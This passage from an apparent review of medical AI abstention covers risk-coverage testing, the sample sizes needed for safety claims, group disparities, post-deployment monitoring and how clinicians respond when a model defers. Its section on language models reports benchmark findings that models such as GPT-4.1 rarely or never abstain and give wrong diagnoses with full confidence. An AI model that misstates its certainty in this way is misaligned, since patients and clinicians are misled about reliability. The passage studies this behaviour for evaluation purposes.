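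The main objection to the argument for assignment is that the mistakes may be temporary or may depend on how the software presents its predictions. Radiologists who use the same product for months may learn where it fails. PRAIM's safety net doesn't show the radiologist a probability to combine with a first impression. It prompts a second look at one area after the radiologist has reached a decision, and hundreds of those second looks led to recalls. MASAI's better sensitivity also came from an arrangement that included assistance. Neither study compared assistance with strict assignment, so these results don't refute the argument, but they do count against applying it to every form of assistance.

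CoDoC assigns cases in this way, but Dvijotham and colleagues did not compare it with assistance. Assignment also means that no clinician sees the model's share of the cases, so nobody can notice a disease that the model can't report. A hospital should therefore compare assignment with assistance on a particular task, with its own clinicians, before showing them a prediction on every case.

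## Testing whether the system abstains on the right cases

An abstention layer is useful if it refers the cases that the model would otherwise have got wrong. To test this, a hospital needs the correct diagnosis for every test patient, including those the system referred. It also needs the label that the model would have given each referred patient. The developers must finalize the model and its thresholds before the test. They must not have used the test patients to train the model or set the thresholds, because a threshold usually performs better on the patients used to choose it.

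### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases a model answers (selective risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage). Testers rank patients by the model's confidence in its predictions, then calculate the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on until they have included everyone.

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 patients, so its selective risk at full coverage is 10%. The system then refers the 200 patients with the lowest confidence. If those 200 include 68 of the errors, 32 remain among the other 800 patients, and selective risk falls to 4%. If they include only 20 errors, 80 remain and the risk is still 10%, which is what the hospital could expect from referring 200 patients at random. If they include only 4, the risk rises to 12%, so the labels the system releases are less reliable than with no referral.

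Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, describe two models that are equally accurate at full coverage, when they answer every case, but only one is less confident when it is wrong. That model's error rate falls as coverage falls, and a hospital can use its confidence to choose which cases to refer to clinicians.

A single ranking can't represent an abstention layer with several checks, so testers can run the checks on image quality and unfamiliar input at their planned settings, record how much each one reduces coverage, and then vary the confidence threshold for the remaining patients. They should mark the threshold that the hospital will use and give a confidence interval for the risk there. Risk estimates at the low-coverage end of the curve are imprecise, although they often look excellent. At 5% coverage in a test of 1,000 patients, the system answers for only 50, so a single error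 changes the risk by two percentage points.

### How accuracy can mislead

Selective risk counts a missed disease and a false alarm as the same kind of error, so a dangerous system can have a low selective risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the system refers 200 patients, 30 of them ill. Of the 800 patients it keeps, 20 are ill. It misses 10 of those 20 and raises no false alarms, so its selective risk is 10 in 800, or 1.25%, even though it misses half of the ill patients it keeps.

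| System's decision | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Called ill | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cleared | 10 | 780 | 790 |

The system is right about 790 of the 800 patients it keeps, an accuracy of 98.75%, but it finds only 10 of the 20 who are ill, a sensitivity of 50%. A program that cleared all 800 without looking at them would have an accuracy of 97.5%, so the system's high accuracy comes almost entirely from how few of these patients are ill.

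The 50% is also incomplete because it leaves out the 30 ill patients whom the system sent to a clinician. If clinicians recognised the disease in all 30, the system and clinicians together would find 40 of the 50 ill patients, or 80%. The actual figure depends on how well clinicians diagnose referred cases. A test report therefore needs the full table, so that readers can calculate both the sensitivity on kept cases and the share of all ill patients whom the system and clinicians find together.

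The hospital needs a table like this for each disease and each group of patients. If the 10 missed patients all had the same rare cancer, the remedy might be to refer every case with signs of that cancer. If they all had darker skin, the hospital might have to stop using the system for those patients until the developers retrained it.

### How many patients a safety claim needs

A system can miss no disease in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no misses among n cleared patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. A hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cleared patients without a single miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

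Under the rule of three, if a test finds no misses in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% range for the miss rate is about 3/n. For 300 cleared patients with no misses, that limit is 1 in 100. If the test finds one miss, the hospital needs about 4,750 cleared patients to support a claim that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

A claimed miss rate is meaningful only in relation to how common the disease is. If 1 patient in 2,000 has the disease, even a program that cleared everyone would miss fewer than 1 per 1,000. Measuring sensitivity avoids this problem because it counts only ill patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of them requires testing about 300 ill patients with no misses, or about 6,000 people if 5% are ill. The same arithmetic applies within each group, so a test with 300 cleared patients over the age of 80 can't show a miss rate below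 1 in 1,000 for that age group, however many younger patients it includes.

It can also take years to learn whether a cleared patient was healthy, since doctors rarely do a biopsy on someone with a normal result. The Swedish breast screening trial had to follow women for up to two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### Intensive-care records and 25 conditions

A model that performs well across all patients can do worse on the patients it does not refer. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found this with models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has, such as kidney failure or hardened heart arteries. The main model, MedFuse, combines a chest X-ray with measurements from the electronic record. The researchers referred predictions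 with high entropy, which is highest when the model gives a condition a probability of 50%.

They measured performance with the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used to compare the mammography products. It shows how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. To get the selective AUROC, they referred more and more cases, recalculated the AUROC on the remaining patients each time, and summarised the resulting curve. If abstention worked, the selective AUROC would be higher than the ordinary one.

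| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Average calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse, reweighted training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

MedFuse had a higher AUROC than either single-source model, but its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.705 with abstention. AUROC also fell for DrFuse (0.726 to 0.677) and MeTra (0.707 to 0.661), two other models that combine the same kinds of data. Temperature scaling did not change the selective result, as expected when each condition has only two possible answers.

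The problem did not show up in expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration. This measure groups predictions into bands by confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps. For MedFuse, the average gap was only 2.1 percentage points. When Lechuga López and colleagues calculated it separately for patients with and without each condition, it averaged 49.2 points for those with the condition and 8.9 for those without. For one group of respiratory diseases, the overall error was 0.7 points, but it was 92.1 among patients who had such a disease. Conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them also tended to have worse selective results, and the same was true for DrFuse and MeTra.

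Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a very high calibration error for a single class. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% chance of a disease, and the model correctly predicts 10% for each. It is 90% confident that each patient is healthy and is right about 90 of them, so its overall calibration error is zero. But it is just as confident about the 10 who are ill and wrong about all of them, so the error for that class is 90 points. The high class errors in the study therefore don't prove that the probabilities were wrong, but they do show that the models were confident that many ill patients were healthy. An abstention layer that relies on confidence will not abstain on those patients.

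The drop in selective AUROC may also exaggerate the harm. When a condition is rare, nearly all the model's predicted probabilities are below 50%, so the patients with the highest entropy are the ones with the highest predicted probability of disease. Referring them removes the ill patients whom the model ranked high and leaves the ones it ranked low. The AUROC of the kept patients falls, even though a clinician now sees many of the ill patients. A hospital would need the table of referred, detected and missed patients to know whether the arrangement had become less safe.

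The researchers also tried to fix the problem by reweighting, which makes mistakes on patients who have a rare condition count more during training. Selective AUROC rose from 0.705 ± 0.136 to 0.764 ± 0.098, above the ordinary AUROC, but the average calibration error more than doubled. A designer who looked only at average calibration would have rejected the version that abstained better. However, that version's probabilities would need correcting before use in a cost-based rule such as Chow's. The improvement is also uncertain because the selective figures varied widely. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains across the three combined models as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant.

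The study used past records from one intensive-care dataset and tested the models on patients similar to those in training. It is good evidence that entropy-based abstention can fail on this task, but not that such abstention usually fails in medicine.

### Gaps between patient groups

Abstention can reduce the average error rate while making the labels less reliable for some patients. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, called this an "insidious failure mode" because the system appears to work well unless someone checks each group separately. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

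| Group | Errors with no referral | Patients kept | Errors among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (900) | 90 (10%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Small group (100) | 30 (30%) | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 120 (12%) | 860 | 37 (4.3%) |

The overall error rate falls by almost two-thirds, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 33 percentage points. In the small group, the system refers 40 patients but catches only 9 errors, because the model is confident about most of its mistakes there. This could happen if the model had learned a shortcut that works for the large group, such as a mark that technicians put on the scans of very ill patients at one hospital.

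The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that Jones and colleagues found the widening where models relied on such misleading correlations. A model's accuracy in each group without abstention strongly indicated how large the gap would become. Their remedy was to train the model to do as well as possible on the group with the highest error instead of on the average patient. The groups then started out with similar accuracy, so abstention could work well. A hospital should therefore check the errors in each group before adding an abstention layer, and should not expect the layer to correct a large difference.

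Referral rates can also be unequal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictive uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold will refer more of their members. Referral may help them if a clinician sees them promptly, or harm them if it means a long journey, as it did for many patients in Thailand. The test should report the referral rate and waiting time for each group alongside the errors.

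*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that fairness tests usually cover only broad groups, although confidence-based abstention particularly affects small ones. A test that reports results for women and for people over 75 might miss a problem among women over 75. The paper proposes withholding a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both answers. For small groups with little data, its method makes predictions consistent with those for the larger group they belong to, so people aren't referred just because the data include few patients like them. But in medicine a lack of similar patients can be a good reason for a referral, and a disease may behave differently in a small group.

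Testers also have to compare sensitivity and false alarms between groups at the thresholds the hospital will use. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups but give systematically lower scores to one of them. The AUROC within each group would then be the same, but a shared rule-out threshold would clear more of the ill patients in the lower-scoring group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) compares 133 models on 702,206 chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, and traces the differences to the use of one threshold for everybody.

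Developers can't yet rely on standard tests to check whether a system abstains on the right cases. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that established fairness benchmarks for medical images don't cover referral, and that benchmarks for cooperation between clinicians and AI don't evaluate fairness.

### New hospitals and conformal guarantees

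A system that performs well at the hospital that supplied its training data may do worse at another. A developer with data from five hospitals can train the system and set its thresholds on four, test it without adjustment on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been held out once. The worst of the five results is usually more informative than the average, because a buyer doesn't know which of the five its own hospital will resemble. The test should measure referral rates as well as errors, since referral rates can also change sharply between sites, as they did with IDx-DR.

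A conformal guarantee can also fail when a system moves to a new hospital. In the earlier example, the sets were correct for 95% of patients with a common disease and 45% of those with a rare one, which gave 90% overall because only a tenth of patients had the rare disease. At a specialist hospital where 40% of patients have it, the same system's sets would be correct only 75% of the time (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%), even though only the mix of patients has changed. A new scanner can lower the figure further by reducing the model's probability for the correct diagnosis.

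The guarantee can weaken only as much as the two populations differ. If the probability of every event, such as "the patient has the rare disease and a blurred image", differs by at most 5 percentage points between the hospitals, a 90% guarantee cannot fall below 85%. Nobody can measure that difference for every possible event, so the new hospital has to check the guarantee on its own patients.

The hospital can restore the average guarantee by repeating the calibration with its own diagnosed patients, provided later patients resemble them. If the model is less accurate on these patients, the recalibrated sets will be larger and the system will refer more people. A manufacturer's claim of "90% coverage" is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer also reports which patients it used for calibration and how many cases the system refers at that setting.

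### Diseases left out of training

To test whether the system refers patients whose disease it cannot name, the developers can remove one disease from the training data, retrain the model and test it on patients with that disease. Any label it gives these patients is wrong, so the developers report the share of them that it refers. They repeat this for each disease and list the labels given to patients the system fails to refer, because labelling a melanoma as a harmless mole is much more dangerous than labelling a harmless mole as a wart.

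This gives a separate result for each disease, whereas an average could combine 95% referral for one with 5% for another. However, the retrained models are not exactly the model that the hospital will use, and the omitted diseases are necessarily ones for which the developers had enough cases. The test should therefore also include real cases of conditions that were never on the list, like the scars and inflamed skin that the algorithms failed on in the 2019 skin-image contest.

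### Language models that answer when they should abstain

A large language model can write that it doesn't know or ask for another test, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of classes. To study whether it does either when it should, researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions, which make the answers easy to score but return the model to something close to forced classification.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain from 1,007 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial set of clinical questions. They prepared four versions of each question. One was the original, another added an option to abstain, another removed the most important fact, and the last made both changes. A language model chose which fact to remove. The models they tested include GPT-4.1 and are older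 than today's leading systems. These are some of the AMBOSS results for questions with the option to abstain, when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step:

| Model | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed | Correct, full question | Correct, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 8% | 55% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 66% | 25% | 15% |

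GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the three but never abstained, even though removing a fact lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but nearly as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones. When it did answer a complete question, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 46% when it had no option to abstain. Its abstentions were somewhat better than random, but it answered fewer than half the questions.

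The instructions probably reduced abstention, because they told the models that one option was correct and that they should make their best effort to select it. All four OpenAI models have a recorded abstention rate of zero in every AMBOSS test, a result so uniform that it may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving examples changed abstention little, and turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them slightly less likely to abstain.

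Machcha and colleagues also asked people to judge whether a clinician would abstain on the incomplete questions, and compared these judgements with the answers of Qwen models on 49 questions. Abstention was appropriate for 38 of them, and the models abstained on 5 of those 38, a recall of 13%. They also abstained on 2 of the other 11, so 5 of their 7 abstentions were appropriate, a precision of 71%. Machcha and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but choosing questions at random would have given a precision of about 78%, because most of the questions called for abstention. Seven abstentions are also too few to show that the models distinguished the questions that called for abstention from those that didn't.

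*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter test, MedQAbstain. The researchers removed the correct answer from each question, so that abstaining was always right, and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. Medical knowledge cannot justify an answer to a question the model has not seen, whereas an incomplete question may still contain enough clues for a good guess.

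Removing the correct answer from the options is the closest equivalent for language models to testing a classifier on a disease that is not on its list. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) uses this method and calls any answer to such a question a "false action". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, which tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a human when they should. Many models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

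Scores for newer models vary widely. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* compares 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, though the test could not distinguish it from the next four models. The much older Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at −116.6, which was worse than the score for escalating every patient. Every test of abstention should include that comparison, because a hospital can refer everyone without buying a model. Cortico developed and validated the scoring rules itself, and its first validation round failed three of its own criteria, so the exact scores need independent confirmation.

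A single score can also hide differences between medical specialties. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty estimates depends on the specialty and the type of question. A confidence threshold that works for questions about the heart may therefore fail for questions about the skin.

### Deciding, asking and deferring

Abstention can mean that the model needs another fact or that a clinician should take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) tested the two separately. The researchers took 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of each patient's information, giving 200 situations. At each stage, a model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The researchers did not tell it how much information remained hidden. After receiving a fact, the model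 had to diagnose or defer.

Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the information, Qwen still requested more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. With three-quarters of the information, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults.

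The researchers compared how Qwen responded to facts it had asked for and to facts chosen at random. In 105 situations, it made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving the fact it had requested and 57.1% of the time after a random one. The requested facts may have made Qwen more willing to decide, although the statistical tests were inconclusive. They did not make its diagnoses more accurate, as 64.8% were correct after a requested fact and 66.7% after a random one.

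Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With the option to ask, Qwen correctly diagnosed or referred to a clinician 14 of the 32 situations it had got wrong, and correctly diagnosed 15 of the 63 on which it had abstained. However, it no longer correctly diagnosed 43 of the 105 it had got right.

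Overall, coverage fell from 68.5% to 54%, while the number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30. Selective risk rose from 23% to 28% because Qwen lost far more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at the total number of errors would see a slight improvement. The synthetic data can't be used to measure how often each action was appropriate, because they contain the correct diagnosis but not the best next step.

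*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a way to score deferrals without clinicians labelling each one. The model follows a conversation between a patient and medical staff and decides at each point whether to suggest a diagnosis or defer. Whenever it defers, the researchers run the same input again with deferral disabled, and they count the deferral as correct if the forced diagnosis is wrong. This method works for any model that can produce an answer on demand, but it counts a deferral as a mistake if the model would have guessed correctly by luck.

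The test also tracks the model's outputs after it commits to a diagnosis. On transcripts of simulated emergency calls, its first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of cases, and 16.4% of its outputs from that point on failed to give the correct diagnosis. On conversations from history-taking exams, the figures were 51.2% and 48.3%. A designer who wants such a system to give a diagnosis early therefore has to test it separately on each kind of conversation.

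### Monitoring after deployment

Patients, equipment and software all change after a test, so a hospital has to keep checking. The referral rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct diagnosis. Suppose a system handles 500 cases a week and normally refers 10% of them. By chance alone, weekly referrals would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so a week with fewer than 30 or more than 70 needs an explanation. Staff should also record the reason for each referral. More referrals for blurred images suggest a problem with a camera or its operator, while more for unfamiliar cases may mean a new scanner or a new disease.

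A fall in referrals can be more dangerous than a rise. If a software update makes images look sharper, the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate, and stop referring cases that it gets wrong. Staff would notice only that they had less work. They can't detect these errors from the referral rate, so clinicians also need to audit a random sample of the cases that the system didn't refer, without first seeing the system's labels.

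By the rule of three, a hospital that audits 60 cleared patients a week needs 50 weeks without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only 5 weeks to show that it is below 1 in 100. Audits can therefore detect a serious failure quickly but are slow to confirm a very low error rate. Auditors can find more mistakes by checking extra cases close to the threshold, but they should count these separately, because including them would make the overall rate look too high. The hospital should also link the system's results to later diagnoses, which will reveal some diseases that neither the model nor the auditor could detect at the time.

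The hospital should agree in advance on when to switch the system off, since people who depend on a system will find reasons to wait. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, two misses in the same weekly audit of 60 patients would happen by chance about once in 11 years. Two misses are therefore a reasonable trigger for stopping immediately, and one miss is a reason for an urgent review. Other triggers could be a safety check that has stopped running, a referral rate outside its limits for two weeks, or an untested new scanner or software version.

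A named person on each shift needs the authority to act on these triggers, and the hospital needs enough staff to take over. If the system normally handles 90% of 500 weekly cases, switching it off sends another 450 cases a week to clinicians. A hospital without the staff to handle them will be under pressure to leave a faulty system running, so it should practise switching the system off before relying on that as a safeguard.

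## How clinicians act on referred cases

Most estimates of how well a model and clinicians will perform together come from past records. Researchers take the model's answers for the cases it keeps and the clinicians' recorded answers for the cases it refers, then count the errors. CoDoC's results come from this kind of calculation, which assumes that clinicians who know the system has abstained will make the same decisions as they would without it. Experiments show that this is not always true.

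### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. In an online survey, each clinician worked through nine of 45 written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. This dangerous breathing problem is often due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of these or none. Clinicians rated how likely each cause was and decided whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

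Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, a model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. Before starting, the second group had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

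The researchers used the known correct diagnoses, not an abstention layer, to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They withheld 28, of which only 10% were right. Both groups saw the other 107, of which 91% were right. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to abstention when the system chooses almost perfectly what to withhold. A real abstention layer would withhold more correct predictions and release more wrong ones.

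These are the results for treatment decisions on the 28 mostly wrong predictions:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians' accuracy was 62% without AI, 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions, and 55% when those predictions were withheld. The difference between 62% and 55% is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back almost to the level without AI. However, the rate of missed treatments was 42%, the same as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and the increase from 31% without AI is statistically significant.

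Abstention looks better when measured by diagnosis, the outcome the researchers used to decide how many clinicians to recruit. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. But the errors again shifted towards missed disease, with false positives falling from 28% without AI to 21% with predictions withheld, and missed diagnoses rising from 39% to 46%. Jabbour and colleagues do not mark either change as significant. This pattern suggests that clinicians became less willing to diagnose a condition when the model withheld its score, but no worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

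They offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had answered the question about it correctly. Or seeing scores for some conditions may have brought those conditions to mind more easily, which is known as availability bias. For example, a model might give COPD a score of 88 and withhold its score for heart failure when the patient has both. The clinician then has a good explanation for the breathlessness, and might give steroids without thinking hard enough about diuretics.

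The effects differed between groups of clinicians. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Physicians regained 2 of the 10 percentage points of accuracy they had lost to the wrong predictions, while physician assistants and nurse practitioners regained 13 of 18. These comparisons are exploratory, and the study was too small to test them. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference in missed treatments.

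A more serious weakness of the study is that the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases when the model's predictions were mostly right, which is some evidence against this. Because of a fault in the survey, some clinicians also saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it, but leaving out the second appearances did not change the results.

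### A task where abstention helped

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found a benefit from telling people that a model had abstained. They asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had been too uncertain to classify. Each photograph came with no message, a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction.

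People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder after this message because it led them to expect a difficult picture.

Seeing the prediction made people less accurate on average. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about half of them. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the other three kinds of message. When the model was right, its prediction helped less than it hurt when wrong, because people already tended to agree with the model on those photographs and had little room to improve. On the photographs it got wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway.

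The published averages imply that people who saw both the model's prediction and a statement that it had abstained were right about 59% of the time, hardly better than with no message. This is a reason for caution about Kompa and colleagues' suggestion that an abstaining model could still display its output with a warning.

Abstention may have worked better here than in the hospital cases because the model answers only one question about each photograph. When it abstains, there are no other answers to distract the clinician. In the hospital cases, clinicians could still see other scores beside the missing one.

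The studies also make different comparisons. The people looking at photographs knew throughout that a model was involved, so the researchers measured the effect of the message alone. The clinicians' results without AI date from before they had heard of the model. The accuracy figures for the photographs count missed animals and false alarms together, so they could hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for people with different expertise. An experiment that withheld either one score or all three from similar groups of clinicians would show how much the incomplete list matters.

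### Wrong labels that the system releases

No abstention layer catches every error, so clinicians will see some wrong labels without a warning. The hospital experiment shows how automation bias affects such cases. When clinicians saw model predictions that were right only 10% of the time, their diagnostic accuracy was 53%, which was 10 percentage points lower than without the predictions. They must still have rejected many of the model's mistakes to be right that often.

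Clinicians also relied too little on the model when it was right. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, their treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other, still well below the model's 91%.

Abstention could make automation bias worse, because a clinician who has seen the system abstain may assume that its confidence is high whenever it does make a prediction. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the group that received the deferral message saw very few wrong predictions.

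Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, referring 200 reduced wrong labels from 100 to 32. A clinician checking the remaining 800 labels would see one wrong label in 25, instead of one in 10. Suppose this made the clinician stop checking, so that all 32 errors reached patients. With no abstention, a clinician who checked every label and caught half the errors would let 50 through. Abstention would then be better only if clinicians made fewer than 18 mistakes on the 200 referred patients, who are likely to be the hardest to diagnose.

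### A day of difficult cases

When a system takes over the easy cases, clinicians are left with the ones that take the most time. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists typically spent about half as long on a scan tagged as normal as on one without a prediction. If the same ratio held for average times, removing the 57% of scans tagged as normal would save only about 40% of the reading time. A hospital that cut its reading hours by 57% would leave radiologists too little time for the remaining scans.

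Hard cases may also tire people more quickly and leave them less sure of their judgement. The clinicians in the hospital experiment rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model abstained than when there was no AI, with averages of 1.27 and 1.17 on a four-point scale. But the experiment was a survey that most of them finished in about 20 minutes, with no real patients waiting, so it can't show how clinicians would handle a full day of referred cases.

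Time pressure is probably worse in practice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, warns that rushed health care leaves little room for careful oversight. He thinks the problem is greatest where money is short. A system that reduces the workload is also most attractive in those places.

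### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to point out adenomas. The software was then on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the days it was off in the following three months.

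Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without the software was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, so doctors did not clearly do better with AI than they had before it arrived.

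The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and its centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were working faster, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same. The centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, which could mean that those rates had been unusually high by chance.

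Even if AI caused the fall, these doctors are unlikely to have lost a skill in three months, because they had almost 28 years' experience on average. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and looked less carefully when it was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, suggest that doctors who use AI get less practice at the tasks it does and turn their attention to others. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team said that it had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than give a definitive answer.

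A later study in Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 30.0% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3% and 27.2%, although the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last period, and ordinary improvement over the two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

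Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after AI use had ended, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The effect may therefore be temporary. But a system that abstains helps with some cases and not others, which is closer to the Polish doctors' intermittent use.

Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the results a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over such a long period makes them hard to interpret. In all these studies, doctors still examined every patient. If a system classified 90% of cases alone,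 clinicians would get much less practice, and the colonoscopy results can't show how that would affect their skills.

### Whether a clinician in the loop is a safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a BMJ article, argues that patients cannot depend on clinicians to catch AI errors. In its example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI result could lead to unnecessary treatment, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and may leave the specialist legally liable if the tool is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and relies on doctors with little spare time to care for patients while also reliably detecting an opaque system's mistakes. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The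 Lancet*, similarly describes human oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection.

Oversight may work if hospitals give clinicians what they need to do it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that lists four conditions: clinicians need to know how the system behaves, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. Price also wants hospitals to define what they expect of clinicians. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes between asking a doctor to explain results kindly to patients and asking the doctor to double-check them.

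The reply is sound, but accepting it means accepting much of the criticism, because a hospital that doesn't meet the four conditions can't count the clinician as a safeguard. Even meeting them may not be enough, since the clinicians who saw the model's wrong predictions became less accurate even though they were free to reject them.

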